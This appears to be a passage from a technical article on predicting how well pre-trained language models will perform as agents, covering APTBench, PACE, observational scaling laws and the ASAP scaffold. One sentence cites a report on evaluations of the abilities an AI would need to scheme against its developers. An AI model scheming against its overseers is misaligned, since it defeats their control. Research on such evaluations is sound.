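### Valid commands that score nothing

At step 8 of the date-parser repair, an agent can run the parser's tests by calling the test program directly or by starting it through Python, but exact-match scoring accepts only the command used in the recorded run.

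Sometimes the recorded command isn't the natural next step. In one published set-up question, the plan is to create an environment and install the required packages, and the prompt includes six commands that do this. The expected seventh command installs a package called requests. The plan doesn't mention this package, and the packages could be installed in any order, so a model could answer correctly only by luck or by having seen the README.

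Exact match also makes models harder to rank because it compresses the differences between their scores. On the repair commands, Llama-3.2-3B matched 25.31% and Kimi K2, which has over three hundred times as many parameters, matched 30.29%. This gap is smaller than the margin of error on each score, which is nearly six points with 241 questions. A likely explanation is that about a quarter of the recorded commands are easy to predict, such as rerunning the same script, while most of the others contain edits that no model would reproduce character for character.

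An evaluator could reduce the problem by running the model's command and the recorded command in copies of the same environment and comparing the results. This would accept a command that is worded differently but produces the same result, but it requires the sandbox that APTBench was designed to avoid.

### One score of zero

GLM-4.5 matched none of the 241 repair commands, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air matched 26.97%. GLM-4.5 can write commands, since it had the best score of all fourteen models on the set-up commands, at 43.17%. If its true match rate on the repair commands were even 2%, the chance of it missing all of them would be below 1%. The zero therefore looks like a fault in the test, such as an extra character before every answer or trouble with very long prompts, although Qin, Xi and colleagues don't explain it.

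GLM-4.5's zero in the repair-command column pulls its APTBench software average down to 40.27, below Qwen3-30B-A3B's 41.60. Without that column, GLM-4.5 would lead by 46.03 to 43.34. GLM-4.5 also did better when Qin, Huang and colleagues later had both base models attempt real repairs. It fixed 15.97% of the bugs and Qwen3-30B-A3B fixed 7.38%. In a second scaffold, the figures were 19.73% and 4.00%.

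It is best to check the individual columns before using an average like this. A score of zero, or a large model scoring far below a small one from the same family, is a reason to read the raw answers before comparing totals.

### Wrong options that give themselves away

Multiple-choice scores can also be too high, because a model may recognise the wrong options by how they are written. The six wrong outlines in each report-outline question are altered copies of the right one. Two have sections in the wrong order, two have sub-questions under the wrong headings, one lacks some sub-questions and one has irrelevant additions. The right outline is therefore the option most similar to all the others, and a model could find it without reading the question.

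For finished reports, Qin, Xi and colleagues had the language model make the damaged copies the same length as the original, so a model can't identify the original by its length. But some copies contain typing errors and disordered paragraphs, which a model can detect without judging the research. The wrong research steps include calls to tools that don't exist, which a model can detect by checking the list of real tools in the prompt.

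The language model that wrote the wrong research steps was also told to avoid wording that gave them away as wrong. For example, it had to write "ending the task" rather than "ending the task prematurely". Its style could still make the wrong options recognisable, since it wrote all of them and none of the right ones. This is less of a problem for repair plans, because the right and wrong options come from the same agent.

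The models that produced the right answers may also have an advantage. DeepSeek-V3 generated some of the research runs, and its base version was among the models tested. The base version scored 82.31% on the next-step questions in English, below Kimi K2 (86.64%) and GLM-4.5 (85.50%), so any advantage seems to have been small.

To measure how much the options reveal about the answer, an evaluator could remove the task and the recorded steps from the prompt and leave only the options. A model that still scores far above guessing must be using clues in the options. In the date-parser question, it might choose B without any context because editing usually comes before testing. The evaluator can then drop such questions or report scores both with and without the context.

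### The correlation with SWE-bench Verified

APTBench is meant to predict how good an agent a base model will become. To check this, Qin, Xi and colleagues compared base models' scores with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their post-trained versions. They found a strong positive correlation for both parts of APTBench, whereas general benchmarks had shown only a weak one.

Only six of the twelve models in the comparison with general benchmarks have a base version among the fourteen models tested on APTBench. With six models, even a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.33 and 0.99. The six also aren't independent, since two are successive versions of DeepSeek-V3.

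The two correlations also cover different sets of models. Several models in the comparison with general benchmarks have no public base version, so the comparison with APTBench excludes them. This difference could account for part of the improvement. A fair test would compute both correlations over the same models.

There is no widely accepted agent benchmark for deep research, so Qin, Xi and colleagues compared the deep-research part with SWE-bench Verified as well. Surprisingly, questions about web pages and report outlines predict performance on bug fixing. They may measure something that all good agents need, such as keeping track of a long record. But they may just identify the larger and newer models, whose developers also put more work into post-training. A correlation across models from different developers can't separate these explanations.

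Both correlations became stronger when Qin, Xi and colleagues removed the tasks with very long prompts. In the software part, these were the repair plans and repair commands. They suggest that some models handle long contexts less well, which lowered their scores on these tasks. The column scores point to an additional reason:

| Base model | All eight columns | Without repair plans and commands |
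|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 52.56 | 56.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.01 | 52.24 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 49.93 | 51.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.15 | 51.57 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.60 | 41.64 |
| GLM-4.5 | 40.27 | 48.07 |

The post-trained GLM-4.5 repairs software about as well as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, so its last place in the full average greatly weakens the correlation. GLM-4.5 scored zero in one of the removed columns. Removing that column raises its average by several points relative to the others, which alone could explain much of the better fit.

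Removing the repair plans and commands also changes what the software part measures, because they were its only questions from recorded agent runs. That leaves README instructions, GitHub discussions and separate questions about bugs. The shorter test may well rank base models better, but none of its software questions require the model to continue a long attempt, so its results can't support the claim that cutting up such attempts is a good way to predict agent performance. Choosing which columns to drop after seeing the correlation is also risky with so few models, because some selection will nearly always fit better by chance. The shorter version needs to be tested on models that weren't used to choose the columns.

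### Testing single abilities

Even if the total is a doubtful forecast, the separate columns can help a training team decide what to work on. Kimi K2 chose the right installation plan 84% of the time but identified the supported statements in English reports only 15% of the time, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A team with this result could look at its data on citing sources. The total would have shown only that Kimi K2 was weaker on deep research.

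*IQuest-Q1* uses single abilities in this way. As well as measuring loss on agent trajectories, it divides long-horizon behaviour into atomic abilities and measures how reliably the model performs each one during pre-training and mid-training. The developers use the results to identify what the model lacks, choose data and decide in which order to train on it. They have published neither the list of abilities nor the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether fixing a weakness in one ability improved the finished agent.

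For the date-parser repair, a team might test whether a model can find the function that parses dates, remember the Python version over several steps, predict what an edit will break, and interpret a failing test. If a model fails at one of these skills in isolation, it will probably have trouble with it in the full repair. But success at all four wouldn't guarantee a successful repair, because the model also has to notice when it needs each skill. For example, a question about the Python version tells the model that the version matters, while an agent at step 6 of the repair has to realize this without being told.

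Singhal and colleagues on NVIDIA's mid-training team tried using such tests to choose training data. They measured performance on LoCoDiff, which tests whether a model can work out the final state of a file from its history of changes, and RepoBench, which tests whether it can complete code that depends on other files. They also measured bits per byte on code repositories and on the decisive turns of agent runs. All four measures improved with mid-training, but none tracked post-training results closely enough to guide data decisions. Bits per byte on decisive turns came closest. The team relied on short fine-tuning runs instead, and describes the predictive value of base-model measures, including APTBench, as still contested.

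They didn't run APTBench in this comparison, so the result isn't a direct test of it. They were also trying to detect differences between data mixtures for one model, which were often only a few points on SWE-bench Verified. A test that misses such small differences can still distinguish a model with a trillion parameters from one with 1.7 billion. But a training team usually needs to detect the small differences, and the APTBench correlation doesn't show that the test can do this, because it comes from very different models.

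Training on the tested abilities makes the scores harder to interpret. NVIDIA's data includes documents that show a file, the changes made to it and its final state, which is almost the same format as LoCoDiff. A model trained on these documents will do better on the test, but may not be much better at keeping track of a file while editing it.

*Youtu-LLM* raises the same question for APTBench. Tencent's Youtu Lab, where several of APTBench's developers work, used the benchmark to follow this small model's agent training and added questions on mathematics and tool use. The model's training data includes separate material for planning, reflection, summarising and reading comprehension in deep research. This material may teach the model skills it will need as an agent, but it also provides practice with isolated questions about agents' decisions. Qin, Xi and colleagues suggest that developers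 could use their APTBench method to produce training data on a large scale. If they do, models that have practised APTBench's format will score higher on it, and teams will need a test in some other form to tell whether their agents have improved.

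## Predicting agent scores from a small set of cheap test items

APTBench rewrites agent tasks as exam questions, while *PACE* searches ordinary benchmarks for questions that predict agent scores. Suppose a developer knows the agent scores of a dozen models, called calibration models, and has also given them thousands of short test items on mathematics, coding, planning and other subjects. The developer selects items on which the better agents score higher, then fits a formula that predicts the calibration models' agent scores from their answers. A new model only has to answer the selected items, and the formula converts its answers into a predicted agent score.

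### The formula and the choice of items

In *PACE*, Song and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Salesforce predict the agent score as a weighted sum:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_C x_C

Here x₁ to x_C are the new model's scores on C chosen items. Least-squares regression sets the weights so that the predictions for the calibration models are as close as possible to their known agent scores. The regression also needs a penalty on large weights, because scores from 14 models aren't enough to determine 100 weights.

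A pairwise version predicts which of two models is the better agent. It uses the difference between their scores on each item, with its own weights v:

z = v₁(x₁ − x₁′) + … + v_C(x_C − x_C′)

If z is positive, the prediction is that the model with scores x is better than the one with scores x′.

The items are chosen using two rules. The local rule ranks the calibration models by their score on an item and by their agent score, and favors items for which the two rankings are strongly correlated. The correlation can be positive or negative, so the rule can also select an item that better agents tend to get wrong.

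The global rule also accounts for how informative an item is about the whole pool of test items, measured by its leverage. A singular value decomposition breaks the table of models and items into a few patterns, for example that some models do well on nearly everything. An item's leverage is the sum of its squared entries in these patterns. The global rule multiplies this leverage by the size of the item's rank correlation. The items selected by each rule give a separate prediction, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the two.

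### Four models and three items

In this invented case, each item gives partial credit between 0 and 1, and the evaluator can run only one item per rule. The leverage figures use only the strongest pattern in the table.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Agent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 20 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 26 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 48 |
| Model D | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66 |
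| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | |
| Leverage | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 | |
| Leverage × correlation | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.00 | |

The local rule selects item 1, which puts the four models in the right order. The global rule selects item 2 by a narrow margin. Item 3 has as much leverage as item 2 but is unrelated to the agent scores, so neither rule selects it.

With a single item, the least-squares weight is the sum of x times y divided by the sum of x squared, which is about 72 for item 1 and 64 for item 2. A new model, E, scores 0.7 on item 1 and 0.6 on item 2, so the two predictions are about 72 × 0.7 = 50 and 64 × 0.6 = 38. The final prediction is their average, 44.

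To compare E with C, the evaluator takes the differences, 0.1 and −0.2. If the pairwise weights were 4 and 3, z would be −0.2, which means a 45% chance that E is the better agent.

### Allowing for noise in the agent scores

An agent benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, and a different selection would have given slightly different scores. Song and colleagues simulate this variation with a bootstrap. They randomly draw as many tasks as the benchmark contains, allowing repeats, and recompute each model's average score. They repeat this 300 times and fit the regression to all the resulting averages.

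With the bootstrap, the average error over four agent benchmarks fell from 4.57 to 3.80 points, and the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.39 to 0.67.

It isn't obvious why this works so well. In a least-squares fit, 300 noisy copies of a score have the same effect as 300 copies of their average, which is close to the original score. Part of the gain may come from the penalty on large weights, which has less effect when there is 300 times as much data.

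### Results on 14 models

Song and colleagues chose 100 items for each agent benchmark from a pool of 44,238 items from 19 benchmarks. To test the method, they left out one model at a time, chose the items and fitted the weights using the other 13, and then predicted its score.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research-style questions) | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83.3% |
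| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 2.09 | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs reported with images) | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85.4% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84.4% |

Testing a new model on the 100 items costs less than 1% as much as a full agent evaluation. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $595 at Song and colleagues' price per task. The saving starts only after calibration, which requires running every calibration model on both the item pool and the agent tasks.

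Of the four benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified had the smallest prediction error but the least accurate model ranking. This is probably because the models' scores were close together, so even a poor method could guess them to within a few points. The agent scores came from an index run by OpenHands, which develops the scaffold used for all four benchmarks and reports only a small gap between several leading models on SWE-bench Verified. Song and colleagues also tried lasso regression, which chooses items and weights in one step. Its error on SWE-bench Verified was only 2.82 points, but its ranking was barely better than random, with a correlation of 0.15.

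An error of 2 points is hard to judge without comparing it to the error from predicting the average score for every model. The ordinary correlation between predicted and actual scores on SWE-bench Verified was 0.61, so the predictions account for about 37% of the variation between models. A team choosing between two similar checkpoints needs to know which scores higher, and on this benchmark the pairwise version got about one pair in five wrong.

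With so many items to choose from, some will also correlate with agent scores by chance. Even if none of the 44,238 items were related to agent ability, a few hundred would have a correlation stronger than 0.7 with the scores of 13 models. Testing on left-out models largely guards against this. Lasso, for example, had an average error of 0.51 points on the models it was fitted to and 5.69 on left-out ones, while the error of *PACE* rose only from 2.88 to 3.80. But there were only 14 left-out predictions, so small differences are hard to interpret. The rank correlation was slightly higher with 25 items (0.83) than with 100 (0.81), which is probably noise.

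### Puzzles that predict bug fixing

Of the 100 items chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 34 come from a test on screenshots of web pages and 29 from a set of visual puzzles, although the benchmark's bug reports are plain text. Song and colleagues explain that these items separate the leading models most sharply, whereas nearly all the models can already do the coding items. Another possible reason is that several of the 14 models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, take only text. The image items may predict scores partly because they identify the models that accept images, which include all the leading closed ones.

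By the team's classification, only 4 of the 100 items involve combining information from a long text, and only 3 involve recovering from errors. The date-parser repair depends on both skills, since the agent has to remember the line about Python 3.6 and correct its own edit after the invoice test fails. The chosen items can still predict the agent score if models that are good at the skills most of the items test also tend to be good at these two. But if a training team improves only long-context memory, its agents might get better without any change in the prediction.

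Qin, Huang and colleagues object more generally that a predicted score does not show how a model behaves. A team could not learn from a forecast of 44% whether the model ignores requirements, never runs the tests or fails to submit.

### No base model among the fourteen

The calibration models were all post-trained: GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 and K2.5, MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5, and Qwen3 Coder. Song and colleagues suggest that developers could use the method to monitor training checkpoints, but their results don't show that it works on pre-training checkpoints.

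All the chosen items require the model to follow instructions. When a post-trained model fails one, it probably lacks the ability being tested, and the item weights were fitted on that assumption. But a base model may fail because it writes another question instead of answering the one it was given. If model E did this and its score on item 1 fell from 0.7 to 0.1, its predicted agent score would fall from 44 to 23, even though it would be just as capable after post-training.

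Worked examples or likelihood scoring would avoid many of these failures. But the weights were fitted to a different measurement, so the evaluator would have to retest the calibration models using the new method.

Early checkpoints also fall outside the calibration range. Items that separate Claude Opus from Gemini may be so hard that every checkpoint fails them and gets the same prediction. Easier coding items could distinguish the checkpoints, but the selection method excludes them because nearly all the calibration models solve them. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for any model with an unusual architecture or training method, and they recommend updating the calibration set regularly.

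When predictors disagree widely, their predictions may be unreliable. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing scores on 133 benchmarks, uses such disagreement to estimate how far each prediction can be trusted. In the example of the base model that failed item 1, the local prediction would be 7 and the global one 38, so the model's answers would be worth reading.

The method also fails if developers train on the chosen items. If model E had memorised items 1 and 2, its predicted score would rise to 68, above that of the best calibration model, even though it would be no better as an agent. Developers can train on the items by accident, because the source benchmarks are public and pre-training data comes largely from the web. Song and colleagues suggest keeping the items secret, replacing them from time to time or drawing a new set for each test.

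### Calibrating on base models instead

Predicting agent scores for base models would require fitting the formula to a different table, one that pairs each base model's item scores with the same model's agent score after post-training. The formula would then predict how good an agent a base model becomes under a typical post-training recipe, so a team with an unusually good or bad recipe would have to adjust the prediction.

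Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, collected ten such pairs and compared the base models' scores on whole benchmarks with the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Four of these benchmarks, all on coding, are also in *PACE*'s item pool. Their rank correlations with the SWE-bench Verified scores were −0.39 for HumanEval, 0.09 for MBPP, 0.455 for LiveCodeBench and 0.83 for RepoBench.

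Yu and colleagues partly attribute the low figures to bunched scores, with MBPP ranging only from 67 to 86. But the RepoBench scores ranged even less, from 73 to 83, and gave the best ranking, so bunching can't be the whole explanation. With ten pairs, a measured correlation of 0.83 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.96. The results suggest that some cheap tests of base models contain information about the finished agent, but that an evaluator can't tell which ones without calibration.

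Collecting the data is the main obstacle, because few developers release both versions of a model, and every base model would have to answer the same items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) proposes a method that works with whatever answers exist for each model, so the models don't all have to answer the same items.

### Observational scaling laws

The idea of predicting agent results from simple benchmarks is older than *PACE*. Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it and usually hold only within one model family. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced computing power with measured abilities so that they could combine many families.

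They took 77 base models from 21 families and eight common benchmarks. A principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that differ most between models, reduced the eight benchmarks to three components with about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. With S₁ to S₃ for a model's values on these components, the predicted score on a harder task is

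score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α))

The S-shaped curve keeps predictions between 0 and 1, which the weighted sum in *PACE* does not.

For agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues switched to instruction-tuned models, including closed ones. They fitted the curve on the weaker models and used it to predict the scores of the top tenth, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection of agent tasks and GPT-4 alone on another. The predictions were accurate even though these models scored more than 10 points above those used for fitting. This is encouraging, but one or two models per test is very little evidence, and the agent result involved no base models.

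HumanEval had a large weight in both agent predictions, but among the ten base models of Yu and colleagues, HumanEval scores had a slight negative rank correlation with later agent performance. The two groups of models differ in many ways, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but a formula fitted in 2024 would probably have misjudged the base models of 2026.

Another of their experiments is closer to what a pre-training team needs. They fitted one curve to base models' scores on school mathematics problems with plain prompting and another to their scores with step-by-step reasoning. They fitted both curves on weaker models and used them to predict how much reasoning would help stronger models. Fitting on twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same accuracy as fitting on the full 47. A team could try the same with agent scores before and after post-training, though post-training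 changes a model far more than a prompt does, and twelve models may not be enough.

### Testing for persistence and adaptability

Both methods rely on existing tests. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues instead start from the abilities that long tasks seem to require and build simple tests for them (*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, NeurIPS workshop, 2025). They call these abilities precursors and give persistence, dexterity and adaptability as examples. In the date-parser repair, an agent would need persistence to keep going after the invoice test fails and adaptability to abandon the edit that caused the failure.

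A program generates the tests, so it can produce new ones that no model has seen. Scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test takes about ten steps but correlates strongly with many that take hundreds. Brown and colleagues call the results preliminary. Their predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars, and the highest of several correlations would probably be lower on new models.

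A plausible precursor can also turn out to predict little. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports this for tests of abilities an AI would need to scheme against its developers.

Precursor tests have an advantage over the items in *PACE* for evaluating a base model, because the model has to act and then respond to the results. Ten steps also take little enough compute to repeat at every checkpoint. But Brown and colleagues tested agents, and a base model can take ten steps only if the scaffold presents the task in a form it can continue.

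## Running the pre-trained model in the real environment

Instead of using proxies, an evaluator can put the base model in a sandbox with a real task and grade the result. Qin, Xi and colleagues ruled this out for base models in 2025, but a year later Qin, Huang and colleagues, all eight of whom had worked on APTBench, did it with a procedure they call ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation). ASAP leaves the model's weights unchanged and changes only the text that passes between the scaffold and the model.

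### How an attempt runs

A base model continues documents, so ASAP presents the task as an unfinished document, with no system prompt and no chat template. The document opens with the task and a reference prefix, which is the first three steps of another agent's run on the same task. The model then writes a thought under a Markdown heading and one action between XML tags. The scaffold stops it there, runs the action and adds the output to the document. This loop repeats for at most 30 steps.

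The prefixes come from three post-trained models: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7. For each task, the team picked one of these models' runs at random, and every base model continued from the same three steps. The team checked that these steps didn't contain the fix.

The scaffold intervenes in two situations. If the model tries to submit before it has edited any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission with a short hint that it needs to edit at least one. If the model keeps issuing the same action, the scaffold drops the repeated action and suggests a different approach. The scaffold gives each hint only once, so it accepts a second empty submission as the model's answer and ends the attempt if the model loops again.

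In the date-parser repair, the prefix would consist of listing the files, reading the parser and reproducing the crash. This is an invented stretch of the document around the point where the base model takes over:

| Step | Written by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reference agent | I'll reproduce the crash before changing anything. `<bash>python -c "import dates; dates.parse('2026-03-04T10:15')"</bash>` |
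| 3 | Scaffold | `<observation>ValueError: unconverted data remains: T10:15</observation>` and the heading `## Thinking` |
| 4 | Base model | The format string has no time part. Before I edit it, I'll check which Python versions the project supports. `<bash>cat setup.cfg</bash>` |
| 4 | Scaffold | `<observation>python_requires = >=3.6</observation>` and the heading `## Thinking` |
| 5 | Base model | I need to stay compatible with 3.6. Now the existing tests. `<bash>cat tests/test_dates.py</bash>` |

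The base model starts with the right file open, but it has to find the line about Python 3.6 itself. If it goes straight to an edit at step 4, it will see no warning in the document.

The model can write up to 2,048 tokens per step. The scaffold samples at temperature 0.7, which somewhat raises the probability of likely tokens, and excludes the least likely tokens, which together hold 5% of the probability. Observations can be up to 100,000 characters long, but those in the prefix are limited to 3,000. That is less than a hundred lines of typical code, so if the prefix includes a long file, the model will often have to open it again.

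### Six base models in four settings

Qin, Huang and colleagues adapted four existing scaffolds in this way. Two of them, SWE-agent and OpenHands, ran the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. The others ran Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. Each model made eight independent attempts at every task. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, also called Pass@1:

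| Base model | SWE-bench Verified (SWE-agent) | SWE-bench Verified (OpenHands) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70 | 37.52 | 25.84 | 29.44 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 39.23 | 26.69 | 26.31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 32.95 | 19.80 | 20.53 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97 | 19.73 | 16.01 | 23.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 4.00 | 13.76 | 17.36 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.12 | 4.67 | 12.50 | 14.64 |

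Every column has the same two models at the top, the same two in the middle and the same two at the bottom. The rank correlation between the two SWE-bench columns is 0.89 rather than 1 because the models within two of these pairs swap places, and one of those pairs was only 0.26 points apart to begin with.

The newer generation of models is much better. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is about the same size as Qwen3-30B-A3B but fixed nearly five times as many bugs in SWE-agent and almost ten times as many in OpenHands. Size alone explains little, since GLM-4.5, with 355 billion parameters, fixed fewer bugs than Qwen3.5-9B in both scaffolds.

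Repeated attempts show whether a model solves a task reliably or only sometimes. Qwen3-30B-A3B fixed 24.2% of the bugs at least once in eight attempts with SWE-agent, but fixed none in all eight. MiMo-V2.5 fixed 59.4% at least once and 16.4% (82 of 500) every time.

The weak models do surprisingly well outside SWE-bench. Qwen3-30B-A3B succeeded in 13.76% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench but solved only 20.22% of the tasks at least once, so it must have solved largely the same tasks each time. Those tasks may be easy, but the reference agent may also have done part of the work, since three commands can complete much of a simple command-line job and three good searches can find the document that answers a research question. One way to check would be to grade the environment after the prefix, before the base model acts.

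### The effect of the text format

To see how much the format matters, Qin, Huang and colleagues gave two of the models the same 100 bugs in four formats, with three attempts per bug. These are the success rates in percent:

| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON only | 4.33 | 14.67 |
| Markdown only | 21.67 | 30.67 |
| XML only | 27.00 | 38.00 |
| Markdown with XML | 33.00 | 42.00 |

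Most current tool-calling interfaces use JSON, a strict notation for structured data. An agent that writes code in JSON has to put a backslash before every quotation mark and encode every line break, and one mistake can make the whole turn unreadable. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded in 13 of 300 attempts (4.33%) in this format, each time on a different bug. That would fit a model that can often fix these bugs but seldom completes an attempt without a formatting error.

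The combined format probably works best because it resembles text in the models' training data. Technical web pages often mix Markdown prose with commands, and the tags clearly mark where each command ends. An evaluator who had tried only JSON would have concluded that base models can hardly act as agents. Even the best result in the table may underestimate the models, since an untried format could raise the scores further.

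The format had much less effect on the gap between the two models. MiMo-V2.5 led by 9 to 11 points in all four formats. But both are strong models of the same generation, and a weaker model might lose more from an awkward format.

Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA had similar trouble getting base models to act. They recorded the run as plain text with a label before each entry, and ended the prompt with the label that introduces an action. One model still continued in prose instead of writing an action 47.9% of the time, and in more than half of those cases it made up a tool result or a user message. The team then started writing the first characters of the action for the model, so that its first token was already part of a command. In a small test, this raised the share of usable actions from 27% to 50% and the share of actions that edited the code from 10% to 27%.

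Yu and colleagues also let the model write a short plan before each action, and the share of usable actions fell from 56% to 38%. ASAP has the model write a thought before every action, yet its scaffold could parse over 99% of the turns from a late checkpoint of the team's internal model. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that base models can reason before they act if the surrounding text makes clear what comes next.

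### What the opening steps give away

The reference prefix is the part of ASAP that is hardest to defend. It comes from a strong post-trained agent working on the same task. Qin, Huang and colleagues compare it to the worked examples in few-shot prompting, because it shows the model what a step looks like. They also acknowledge that it provides "lightweight task navigation". In the date-parser repair, the prefix shows the model which file to open and how to reproduce the crash. In a project with thousands of files, finding the right one can be a large part of the work.

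They varied the length of the prefix on the same 100 bugs, and then replaced the three steps with new ones from a different agent, GLM-5.3-Flash:

| Prefix | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.00 | 28.00 |
| 1 step | 27.67 | 32.00 |
| 3 steps (default) | 33.00 | 42.00 |
| 3 steps from GLM-5.3-Flash | 34.00 | 44.33 |

The first row is the most important. Without any help from another agent, both models still fixed about a quarter of the bugs, roughly 70% as many as they fixed with the full prefix. So the prefix helps, but it isn't the source of the ability, at least for these two models. Nobody has run this comparison for the weaker models or on the other two benchmarks.

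Replacing the prefixes changed the success rates by at most 2.33 points, and the share of bugs fixed at least once in three attempts by at most 3 points. This is evidence that the choice of reference agent matters little. The objection about navigation remains, because two competent agents will probably open mostly the same files in their first three steps.

Comparing the results for different numbers of steps doesn't show whether the steps help by demonstrating the format or by giving directions either. A single step already shows the complete format, with a thought, a command and its output, so if only the format mattered, the first step should bring most of the gain. It added about 4 points for each model, and the next two steps together added another 5 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 10 for MiMo-V2.5. These later steps are more likely to open the relevant files. MiMo-V2.5 also more often keeps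 exploring without ever making an edit, so one would expect it to benefit more from directions. But two more examples of the format could also help, and with only 100 bugs, each score has a margin of error of seven or eight points.

A prefix from an unrelated task would separate the effect of the format from the effect of navigation. The model would see another task and its first three steps, in the same format, and then start its own task from the beginning. If this prefix also raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score from about 24% to about 33%, the 9-point gain would come from the format. If the score stayed near 24%, the gain would come from navigation. The evaluator would have to mark clearly where the first task ends, because a base model may otherwise look for files from the wrong project. A second control could use a prefix from the right project that contains only commands that need no judgement,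 such as listing the files and printing the recent changes.

More seriously, when the team tried prefixes longer than three steps, some included parts of the fix. The safe length also depends on the run. If an agent happened to read the date-parser project's configuration file at step 2, the prefix would reveal the Python 3.6 requirement to every model tested, and the task would lose its main difficulty without anyone noticing.

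The sample of 100 bugs also exaggerates the difference between the two models. MiMo-V2.5 leads by 9 points on the sample but by only 3.5 on all 500 bugs with the same scaffold, and it falls behind in OpenHands. Qin, Huang and colleagues point out that it stays ahead with every prefix length, but all these comparisons use the same 100 bugs, on which it seems to do relatively well.

### Thirty steps is a short run

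The date-parser repair takes thirteen steps, so it would fit within the limit, but many software tasks would not. The agent records that Singhal and colleagues collected contain about 30 tool calls each on average, so many of those runs were probably longer than ASAP allows. Base models may need even more steps than finished agents, because they repeat commands unnecessarily and often continue working after the bug is fixed. ASAP tests whether a model can carry out a short repair, but it provides little evidence about tasks that take an agent hundreds of steps.

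Scores from Qin, Huang and colleagues seem low in general. The post-trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fixed 49.4% of the bugs when they ran it in the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold, while Yu and colleagues list 69.2% for the same model. Possible causes include a tight step limit and differences in scaffold and sampling. Whatever the cause, post-training probably improved this model by much more than the 15 points between its two ASAP-era scores.

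The effect of the step limit would be easy to test by running ASAP with limits of 30, 60 and 120 steps. If the scores kept rising, the 30-step score would understate what the model can do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) varies both the number of independent attempts, k, and the number of rounds in which the agent may use its tool, T, with Pass@(k,T) as the chance of at least one success. Some of its questions ask for a fact about a person whom the agent must first identify. The second search depends on the result of the first, so an agent limited to one search per attempt can't make up for the missing round by trying more often.

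Their study compares a "base" agent with trained versions of it. The base agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training, so the study doesn't test a pre-trained model. Papers on reinforcement learning often use "base" to mean the model from which training started.

### How much the scaffold changes the score

Qwen3.5-9B fixed 21.85% of the bugs when run in SWE-agent and 32.95% of the same bugs when run in OpenHands, with no change to its weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B instead lost almost half its score when moved from SWE-agent to OpenHands. A single ASAP result therefore applies to a model and scaffold together, and a lead of a few points may disappear in a different scaffold.

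Post-trained models can perform much more consistently across scaffolds. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three post-trained models attempted 642 software tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold mainly affected token use. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. The exception was Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

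Post-training doesn't guarantee this, though. After a full round of fine-tuning, one of NVIDIA's models scored between 42.1% and 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified across the six scaffolds Singhal and colleagues used. When they mid-trained the same model on a mixture that included agent records from more than ten scaffolds, then fine-tuned it in the same way, the range was 50.0% to 63.5%. Every score rose, and the lowest rose more than the highest. A base model may likewise do well in an unfamiliar scaffold because its training data included varied agent records. An evaluator comparing base models should use at least two scaffolds and trust only the differences that appear in all of them.

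### Five scores of zero

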